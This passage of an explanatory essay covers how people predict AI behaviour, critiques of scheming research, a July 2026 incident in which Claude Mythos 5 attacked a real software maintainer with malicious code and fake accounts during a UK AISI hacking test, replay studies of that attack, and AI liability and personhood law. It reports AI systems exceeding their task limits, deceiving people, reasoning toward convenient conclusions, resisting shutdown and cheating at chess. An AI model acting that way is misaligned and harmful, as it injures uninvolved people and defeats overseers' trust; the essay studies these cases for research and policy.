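- how broadly the dataset pushed it toward misbehaviour in general
- how often the model already chose the misaligned option before training

An AI system that could search the whole dataset supplied the second and third numbers, and the formula relied mostly on the third. Given one case where the problem had become worse and one where it had not, the formula gave the higher probability to the first about 80% of the time. The best of the leading models that simply gave a probability did so 65% of the time, and a model fine-tuned to make these forecasts did so 68% of the time. The formula's Brier score was 0.134. The problem became worse in only about 22% of the test cases,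 so a forecaster who always said 22% would have scored 0.17, while one who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Most of the formula's improvement over 0.25 therefore comes from knowing that these failures are uncommon.

If the same holds for people, a specialist who works through a fixed list of evidence may predict much better than one who relies on an overall impression of the model. Nobody seems to have tested this with human forecasters. The study's outcomes come from multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough guide to what a model does in an open conversation.

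### How people generalize from one answer to the next

Laypeople usually can't inspect a model's training data, so they judge a chatbot by what they have seen it do. To study how people do this, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked online participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to arithmetic.

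For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI system's answer to one did not change how people expected it to do on the other. When people did revise their expectations, they did so fairly predictably. BERT, a small language model trained to predict these changes, estimated that people would revise their expectations 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people would conclude little about a system's ability to answer a hard chemistry question if it got an easy question about colour right, but they would doubt that it could do chemistry if it got the colour question wrong.

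This is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who fails at easy things will usually fail at hard ones, but language models have different patterns of strengths. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly worked out an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football team but failed on an almost identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

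A more capable model can be worse in practice if people choose what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than a user who realises that the first model can only do arithmetic.

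The researchers scored how well people's expectations matched eight models' answers. If a person thinks an answer has probability b of being right, the score is b when the answer is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. α sets how much wrong answers count. When α is 1, the score suits someone who would use a model whenever they were more than 50% sure its answer was right. When α is 99, it suits someone who would need to be 99% sure, as with medical advice. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the maximum was 1.

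Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the 90% threshold (0.408). At 99% it scored lowest (0.379), while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392). The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The difference at 99% is very small, and it comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. This part of the study also used BERT's estimates of what people would expect, rather than people's own judgments about GPT-4. Participants knew they were judging a language model but not which one, and had seen only one of its answers. All eight models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. The more lasting finding is that people expect a language model's abilities to follow roughly the same pattern as a person's, and are sometimes wrong.

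### Predicting an algorithm without knowing how it works

Laypeople do much better in some conditions. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 participants predicted how 25 algorithms would rank social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of the algorithms, with no explanation of how it worked. They then predicted which post in each pair of new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

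The researchers had proposed that people can predict an algorithm if it meets three conditions. It must be based on a single idea, that idea must come readily to mind, and the algorithm must apply it much as the person would. Participants were most accurate when an algorithm met all three conditions, and close to chance when it failed any of them.

Technical complexity made much less difference. People could predict some algorithms that used large language models, but not some that only counted certain words. In the researchers' example, a language model decides whether a post is about politics. Most people could predict its decisions by asking themselves the same question, without knowing anything about the model's hundreds of billions of parameters.

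This shows that people can predict a system accurately without understanding its mechanism. Someone who wrongly believed that human moderators were ranking the posts might still predict the order correctly. Navigators can likewise steer by treating the stars as points on a sphere around the Earth, although no such sphere exists.

The third condition may also explain participants' mistakes in the study by Vafa and colleagues. Difficulty is a familiar and simple idea, but questions that are difficult for a person are often not difficult for a language model, and vice versa. If this is right, imagining oneself in a chatbot's place should work well for questions such as whether a message is rude, but badly for questions such as whether the chatbot will make an arithmetic mistake.

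The feed algorithms performed only one task, though, and could not respond to obstacles or change their methods. The experiment therefore shows that laypeople can work out what a system is sorting for, which is simpler than predicting how an AI agent will pursue a task over several hours.

### Predicting the personality of a chatbot

People seem less accurate about chatbots they design themselves. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), online participants wrote the instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. The researchers compared their expectations of its traits, such as empathy or toxicity, with scores calculated from the model's internal activity. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse.

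To score empathy, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity when it was told to be empathetic and when it was told to be cold, and took the difference. They then measured how far a participant's instructions moved the model's activity in that direction. Similar patterns can control how models behave, so the score is a reasonable prediction of a chatbot's personality, but a participant who expected a warm chatbot might have been right about how it would talk even if the score was low. A better test would compare both the expectation and the score with the chatbot's actual conversations.

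The researchers also built a display that showed some participants the scores. It significantly increased their trust in the chatbot but did not change how they revised their instructions. Giving laypeople technical information may therefore make them more comfortable with a system without changing how they design it.

### Why forecasting capability is not the same as judging agency

Vafa and colleagues measured whether people can tell what a model is able to do. Forecasts of AI progress, such as the year in which an AI system will first pass a certain exam, are also about capabilities. These forecasts are easy to score, but a good record on them is only weak evidence that someone can judge agency, so it doesn't make that person an authority on AI in general.

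One reason is that the two tasks use different information. A person can forecast exam scores well from past scores and how much money and computing power developers are spending, without having an opinion about whether a model has goals. Someone could have predicted GPT-4.1's scores on every coding test without expecting that training it on insecure code would make it praise Nazis. Conversely, a tester who can reliably predict how today's model will react to being refused something may not know what next year's model will be able to do.

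A model can score well on an exam for many reasons. It might keep working toward the right answer, or the questions might resemble its training data. To tell whether a system has a goal, a forecaster has to predict how it will behave when its abilities stay the same but something else changes, such as its instructions, its incentives or the obstacles in its way.

Judging what a model can do and predicting what it will do are overlapping skills. Emergent misalignment was stronger in more capable models. Evans suggested to 80,000 Hours that this may be because weaker models do not fully understand why it is deceptive to give a trusting user insecure code. A system also can't carry out a plan beyond its abilities. Knowing what a model can do therefore helps to rule out some behaviours, but it doesn't show which of the remaining ones will occur.

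Researchers could test people's predictions with the method that Smolin and Wilder used to predict a model's decisions from its inferred beliefs. Participants could read a model's three answers about how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, and give probabilities for its 13 decisions about that patient. Researchers could score engineers, doctors and frequent chatbot users on the same cases, and compare them with the statistical formula. To cover goals as well as beliefs, they could change what the model stood to gain and ask everyone to predict again.

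## What do safety tests and incidents show about goals in AI systems?

Some AI systems will continue with a harmful way of completing a task even when they have clear information that it would hurt a real person. The main evidence comes from a July 2026 incident, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, and from replays that investigators ran afterwards. Neither the incident nor earlier tests give much reason to think that any current system has a hidden goal of its own. Many of the earlier tests also had serious flaws, and some of the sharpest criticism of them came from researchers at the institute where the incident later happened.

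### The comparison with ape language

Safety researchers define "scheming" as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", meaning goals that a system's makers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Everyone who wrote the paper worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

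Research on teaching apes to sign seemed very successful at first. A chimp called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers recorded such combinations without calculating how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his own chimp, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. He then recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange, which an animal could produce by signing almost at random until food arrived.

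Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in work on scheming. They say that many claims rest on anecdotes, many experiments lack proper control conditions, and researchers have not agreed on what would count as scheming. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics. The model did so, and the researchers warned governments about models that hide their abilities, although the result is just as consistent with models following instructions.

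Tests of whether models resist being shut down have a related problem, because they can give models conflicting instructions. Researchers have told models to get as many correct answers as possible, often "at all costs", and also to shut themselves down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If models wavered just as much over desserts, their wavering over shutdown would not be evidence of a drive to survive. If they ignored the shutdown instruction more often than the dessert one, that could strengthen the case for such a drive.

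Their last charge is that researchers use mental language that their findings do not support. In a 2024 experiment, Järviniemi and Hubinger cast a model as an assistant at a fictional electric-car company and told it to write positive comments about the company's research. When they later asked it to report any unethical requests, it did not mention the comments, and they called this spontaneous deception. But the model may not have classed the request as unethical. To deceive someone, a system has to give out false information while keeping an accurate picture to itself, and the experiment did not establish the second part. (Olli Järviniemi later became the lead author of AISI's study of the July 2026 incident.)

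Summerfield and colleagues do accept that OpenAI's o3 model cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But they object that the same study also counted unexpected moves as cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. They say it might simply have played badly.

### What was measured under the name "evaluation awareness"

Needham and colleagues gave language models transcripts of conversations, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance. The researchers concluded that models can identify when they are being evaluated, and used the word "know" in their paper's title.

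Summerfield and colleagues reply that sorting other transcripts is different from recognising one's own situation. A program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without being able to detect whether its own computer is indoors.

This is correct about the experiment, but describing what is missing as "first-person subjective experience" sets the wrong standard. A model could behave better whenever it detected signs of a test, even if it felt nothing. Agency depends on whether the model applies the distinction to its own situation and acts on it. Researchers could check this by adding or removing signs that a task is a test, keeping the task otherwise the same, and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

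### Stories that outrun the evidence

One of the most repeated anecdotes comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. In the usual version, the model could not solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to have poor eyesight. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter describes the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling the usual version on television as a sign that AI can already manipulate people. She calls his account "wildly misleading".

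Gefter argues that stories about AI learning to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models. That may well explain why the stories spread, but it doesn't establish whether a particular one is true. According to the correction to the TaskRabbit story, GPT-4 didn't do most of the planning that people credited to it. It did lie about its eyesight, but how much that lie shows depends on what hints the researchers gave it.

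Moltbook, a 2026 social network for AI agents, raised the same problem because people disputed how much humans had directed the posts. A complaint about an agent's owner might come from a model that nobody had asked to complain, a model following its owner's instructions, or a person. The post could read the same in each case, so it is poor evidence of what the agent would do without human direction. To find out, someone would need to see the owner's instructions and run the agent again without them.

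### How researchers defend tests of this kind

People usually defend a striking example by saying that it shows what a model can do. In one study, a model acting as a stock trader under pressure lied about an insider tip. The researchers called the result "an existence proof" and said they were not estimating how likely the behaviour was. This is fair, as long as nobody cites the result as an estimate. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a result to a tennis player calling a good serve out. One bad call doesn't show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake, but a pattern of calls could.

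Another defence is that AI improves so fast that slow, careful studies may arrive too late. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison with chimps does not hold here, because the chimps' abilities were not improving every few months. They accept that researchers should sometimes publish early, but think the field favours speed too much.

In its summer 2026 tests, Anthropic says its researchers "actively look for" serious misbehaviour under controlled conditions, so the results are not a sample of ordinary use. The company also cites the attack on the matplotlib maintainer as a warning from outside the laboratory. AISI says finding out whether a model will misbehave is a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

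Researchers also publish results that are not alarming. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for models sabotaging research and found no confirmed cases, although models often refused to do the research. This is weak evidence against the suggestion that people who worry about scheming will find it wherever they look.

### The July 2026 incident

The AISI incident arose during a test of hacking ability, not in a scenario written to produce deception. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that normally limit such work. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

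AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and made fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI says it caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". It also reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

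The test conditions made this more likely. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models toward more extreme methods. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. However, Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* says that in some cases an agent took the harmful route immediately, despite having instructions for the intended one.

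Such incidents seem to be rare outside these conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's testing and training, for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found four serious incidents, all during hacking tests. Most of the transcripts searched presumably gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone, so this rate can't be compared directly with nine runs in 43, but it suggests that the setting matters a great deal.

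### Replaying the attack

After the incident, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was dealing with real people. In the original run, the model called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this possible confusion explained the attack.

When a task is too long for a model to keep all its earlier work in its context, the model continues from a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. In some trials, Mythos 5 continued the task with simulated tools, so nothing reached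 the outside world. In others, the researchers asked it about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked just as often as before. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 trials.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 trials. This is concerning, as the researchers said, but the prohibition's effect is just as informative. It cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, whereas facts about the victim had made no difference.

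Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap.

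These replays address several of the complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp*. The researchers repeated each condition, changed the information step by step, and counted what the model did. Their main result doesn't depend on treating the model's written reasoning as its real thoughts.

Their use of mental language is easier to question. They suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at completing its task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more bad arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which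 would have made the attack acceptable.

That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, so one would expect most bad arguments to favour the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whatever caused them. It is more telling that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as it got further into the task, although it had found nothing to support this. A better control would be a replay in which the task could continue only if the maintainer was real. If the bad arguments then favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real, it would be reasonable to call the reasoning motivated.

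### Was it only one transcript?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts and included outsiders the model was not supposed to target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not go through with an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning.

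| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
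| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but there is reason to expect them to behave differently. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked too difficult, it might attack when one looked easier. Opus 5.5 should not, if its stated reasons reliably predict its behavior.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer Claude models improved because of better training or because they could tell that they were being tested. The newer models often noted in their reasoning that the challenge might be a test of alignment, or whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

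These comments are closer to full evaluation awareness than sorting transcripts is, because the models made them unprompted and about their own task. But the researchers did not vary the signs of a test, so they could not show that noticing those signs made the models behave better.

### Goal, role or habit?

The simplest goal-based explanation is that Mythos 5 was trying to get the protected data and treated the maintainer as a way to reach it. If so, we would expect it to try other routes when blocked, ignore facts that didn't affect its chances of success, and give up mainly when a route failed. The results fit this well. Information about the victim did not change its conduct, and practical barriers were its main reason for not completing an attack.

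AISI set the goal, though, and nothing in the replays suggests that Mythos 5 had a goal of hurting maintainers, preserving itself or gaining power, so the incident lends little support to popular stories about AI trying to survive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as "fairly confident" that the model's reckless acts were attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means. If the same explanation applies to Mythos 5, it acted covertly and strategically, as in scheming, but in pursuit of the goal the testers had set.

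If getting the data had been Mythos 5's only goal, it would have had as much reason to ignore the prohibition as to ignore the victim, yet the prohibition usually worked. Its goal, if it had one, was more like finishing the task within whatever rules were stated explicitly. Engadget's report of agents that took the harmful route when they already had the intended solution is also hard to reconcile with this account. In a test modelled on the infant experiment with the ball and the obstacle, researchers could replay the attack, offer Mythos 5 a legitimate solution halfway through, and check whether it takes it.

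Another possibility is that Mythos 5 was playing an attacker in what it took to be an exercise. If the simplest version of this explanation were right, the attacks should have become less common as evidence built up that the maintainer was real, but they did not. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 also stated more often that the internet services it used were real than that they were simulated. The explanation works better for the four earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, because Claude had been wrongly told that it was in a simulation with no internet access and so had some basis for treating its targets as fictional.

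The replays don't rule out a more flexible version of the role-play account. A hacking challenge might lead the model to act as an attacker whatever the facts are, while a direct question leads it to respond as the usual assistant, which condemns the attack. This would explain why its answers didn't match its conduct. But it is much less reassuring, because the model would then be playing the attacker toward people it could correctly identify as real. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, whose behaviour on stage does not predict what they will do outside the play. But in July 2026 the model's actions, even if they were role-play, affected someone who had no part in it.

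A test of this version would keep the obstacle and the harmful shortcut but replace the exercise with, for example, an ordinary software job with a deadline. The model should then attack much less often if it was playing an attacker, and about as often as before if it was pursuing its assigned task. AISI's study covered only hacking challenges, so it can't show which would happen.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour the explanation that training may have rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model continue. This habit should have the most influence during long, difficult tasks. That fits the finding that Mythos 5 attacked in situations where its answers to questions indicated that attacking would harm a real person. But direct questions did not remove the biased reasoning, since Mythos 5 produced its bad arguments when asked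 directly whether the maintainer was real. The habit should also depend on how developers trained a model, not only on how capable it is. The researchers had no detailed information about Anthropic's training, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

A narrow habit of continuing what is already under way might explain the replays, which began with the attack in progress. It can't explain the 100 challenges, where Mythos 5 had to find an outsider to target and then take several more steps. A habit flexible enough to do that would lead to nearly the same predictions as a goal, and an interpretationist would probably call it a goal. The two accounts still suggest different remedies. If the attacks come from a general habit of finishing tasks by any means, blocking this route or supplying a legitimate solution would prevent a particular attack. The habit would remain for the next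 difficult task, and only different training would remove it.

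## How should law and oversight deal with the disagreement?

Courts and regulators can deal with most harm from AI systems without deciding whether those systems have goals, because they can hold a person or company responsible for what a system does. The disagreement matters more to people who choose precautions, because someone who expects an AI agent to look for a way around an obstacle will want protection that someone else thinks is unnecessary. But the disagreement affects their decision only when the precaution is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

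### What each mistake costs

Over-attribution can lead people to trust a system too much, as participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence highly did in the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues. An overseer could make a similar mistake by assuming that a model will act on the principles it states. Claude Mythos 5 did not act on its stated principles in AISI's replays. Over-attribution could also help a company shift blame onto its software, although people in the blame experiments mostly still held companies responsible.

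Overseers who attribute too little agency to AI systems can dismiss warning signs. Someone who is sure that a model only predicts text may treat its attempt to get round a block as a glitch. AISI may have made a similar mistake before the July 2026 incident by not telling the models to leave outsiders alone. A user who trusts a chatbot too much often bears the loss personally, but the maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked had no part in the test.

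### When the disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. The precaution is worthwhile on average if pL is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/L.

This table uses invented figures to illustrate the rule. An AI agent could cause a $1 million loss. One group puts the chance at 10%, which makes the expected loss $100,000. Another group puts it at 40%, which makes the expected loss $400,000.

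| Cost of the precaution | C/L | Group that says 10% | Group that says 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 5% | Pays | Pays |
| $250,000 | 25% | Does not pay | Pays |
| $500,000 | 50% | Does not pay | Does not pay |

The groups disagree only about precautions that cost between 10% and 40% of the loss. If a precaution costs less or more than that, they can make the same decision without settling their disagreement about agency.

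An explicit prohibition, like the one that stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks in the replays, takes almost no effort to add, so even someone who thinks an attack very unlikely should include one. Cutting off internet access would protect outsiders better but might make a test less realistic, so people who disagree about the risk could reasonably disagree about whether to do it.

When the groups disagree, it can be worth paying to find out who is right. An overseer who finds their estimates of 10% and 40% equally credible would put the risk at 25%, and would expect to lose $250,000 with or without the middle precaution. Suppose a test could show which estimate is correct. At 10%, the overseer would skip the precaution and expect to lose $100,000, and at 40%, the overseer would pay $250,000 for the precaution. The average loss with the test is $175,000, compared with $250,000 without it, so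 the test is worth up to $75,000. If the precaution cost $50,000, the test would be worth nothing, because the overseer would take the precaution whatever the result.

The rule assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevented the loss only half the time, the threshold would double, and the group that says 10% would only break even on the $50,000 precaution. The rule also considers only the average loss, and people may sensibly pay more than that to avoid something they could not recover from.

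A bigger problem is that the company often pays for the precaution while other people suffer the loss. A company that will never have to pay for the harm has no financial reason to prevent it, however likely it is. Liability law can change this by making the company pay.

### Laws that make someone responsible

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in part as one that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

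"Autonomy" and "objectives" mean much less here than the words may suggest. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system is autonomous enough if it can produce an output that no human has exactly specified. Explicit objectives are goals that the developer encodes. Implicit objectives are goals that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour, and they may come from its training data. Under the guidelines, a system's objectives can also differ from the purpose its provider intended.

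Working out a system's objective from its behaviour is close to taking the intentional stance. But the definition does not mention beliefs, desires or consciousness, and the guidelines use an email spam filter as an example of an AI system. An interpretationist and a philosopher who thinks only living things have goals of their own could therefore agree about which systems the Act covers. Conventus Law complains that "autonomy" has no technical meaning here. That could make it unclear whether the Act covers some simple statistical software, but chatbots and AI agents clearly qualify. The Act places its duties on the people and organisations that provide or use AI systems, not on the systems themselves.

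The EU's new product liability rules depend even less on agency. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, software is a product, and the maker of a defective product must compensate anyone the product injures, even if the maker was not careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and EU Monitor gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. According to an introductory passage in the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A company therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that its software acted on its own.

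Several of the directive's other rules address problems with how people assign blame. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people blamed a user less when the researchers described the AI as two separate parts. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person because a third party also contributed to the harm. Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company can show otherwise. This would help in disputes where only the company has the records.

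However, the directive leaves large gaps. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but in most cases it does not cover property or data that people use for work. It also excludes purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Jake Moffatt get a refund from Air Canada. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent.

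Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough. They disagreed about how much regulation Europe needs, and neither position depends on whether AI systems have goals.

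Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This applies even if the system did act autonomously, a possibility the law leaves open. Its definition of AI mentions autonomy and objectives, much as the EU's does. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts.

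The defence was mostly hypothetical when California legislated against it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which it had succeeded. The only attempt it cited was Air Canada's, taken from a news report that presented the tribunal's paraphrase as the airline's own words. Business groups objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final law expressly lets defendants offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault.

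Judgments about AI behaviour matter again when courts decide what was foreseeable. In its analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that courts may struggle when a system behaves in ways its developers could not foresee. A related question arises under the EU directive, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

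Before Betley and colleagues published their results on emergent misalignment, a company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code could plausibly have said that nobody expected it to praise Nazis. That would be much harder to say now. Under the directive, the relevant period also includes the time after release when the manufacturer still controls the product, for example by supplying updates. A company that ignored new research about a model it was still updating could therefore lose this defence.

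A bill in New Jersey would go further than California's law. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it would classify chatbots as consumer products and could make providers liable even if those providers had taken all reasonable care. That would leave less room for arguments about what a company should have foreseen. The bill was still in committee as of mid-November 2026.

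### Laws that deny AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, including a corporation. AI systems are not legal persons under current US law, and some states want to ensure they never will be. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts bills to ban AI personhood in 12 states since 2022, including those passed in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved another by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026).

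Utah HB 249 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, which it lists alongside land and bodies of water. Tennessee's law, according to FastDemocracy's summary, excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code. Neither law depends on a view about whether AI systems have minds.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient", and *Ohio House Bill 469*, a commentary on the bill, quotes a clause that no AI system shall be considered to possess consciousness or self-awareness. These are claims about experience and do not settle whether a system can plan or pursue goals, so an overseer in Ohio would still need to know whether an AI agent was likely to attack someone's software.

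Legal personhood does not depend on agency or consciousness. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 under a law that does not claim the river is conscious. A legislature could likewise give an AI system some legal status without believing it had goals, or refuse it to a system that clearly had them.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists religious belief, child safety and the wish to keep humans accountable among supporters' motives for the bans. The worry about accountability is reasonable, but a ban on personhood is an indirect way to address it, because preventing people from suing a chatbot does not make its developer pay. California's law instead takes away an excuse that the developer might use. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a similar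 proposal that would prevent people from using AI to avoid liability in criminal cases.

The bans on AI personhood have little immediate effect. AI Frontiers argues that they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood later, and that it is too early to rule out that option. A legislature could repeal its ban if circumstances changed, but AI Frontiers warns that laws can be difficult to undo.

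### Will the law eventually need a category for AI agents?

The best argument for a new category is that an AI agent may have no identifiable owner. Suppose someone sets up an agent that earns money by selling services online and pays for its own computing, and then that person dies or disappears. If the agent later harms someone, the victim may have nobody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares such agents to ships under maritime law, which lets authorities seize a ship and courts hear a case against the ship itself. A similar status for AI agents would let victims claim an agent's money.

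A more ambitious version relies on agency. AI Frontiers describes work by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that it might be useful to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts. A system with goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these could give it a reason to obey the law, even if it were not conscious.

Another argument concerns legal consistency. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that legal systems classify AI as an object, and predicts that court decisions will become more convoluted as AI systems act more independently.

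The main reply is that the people behind an AI system would use its legal status to protect themselves. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) cites Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who warned that companies could hide behind autonomous systems, which it calls "responsibility laundering". Personhood might also reopen the gap that California has closed, because defendants there can still argue that another person or entity was at fault, and an AI system with legal status might count as one.

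In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca explains how owners could exploit this financially. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them. Suppose a company with $10 million set up 100 entities with $100,000 each. If one of them caused $5 million of harm, the victim could recover only $100,000. Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could cause all of them to do harm at once, and insurance works badly when losses happen together.

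The law can also require every AI agent to have an owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which nobody could register an agent without a clear owner, and an agent that lost contact with its owner would lose its authority to act. Banks and other services in the scheme would then refuse to deal with it. This seems better than waiting for ownerless agents to cause harm, but it would not stop an agent that dealt only with services outside the scheme.

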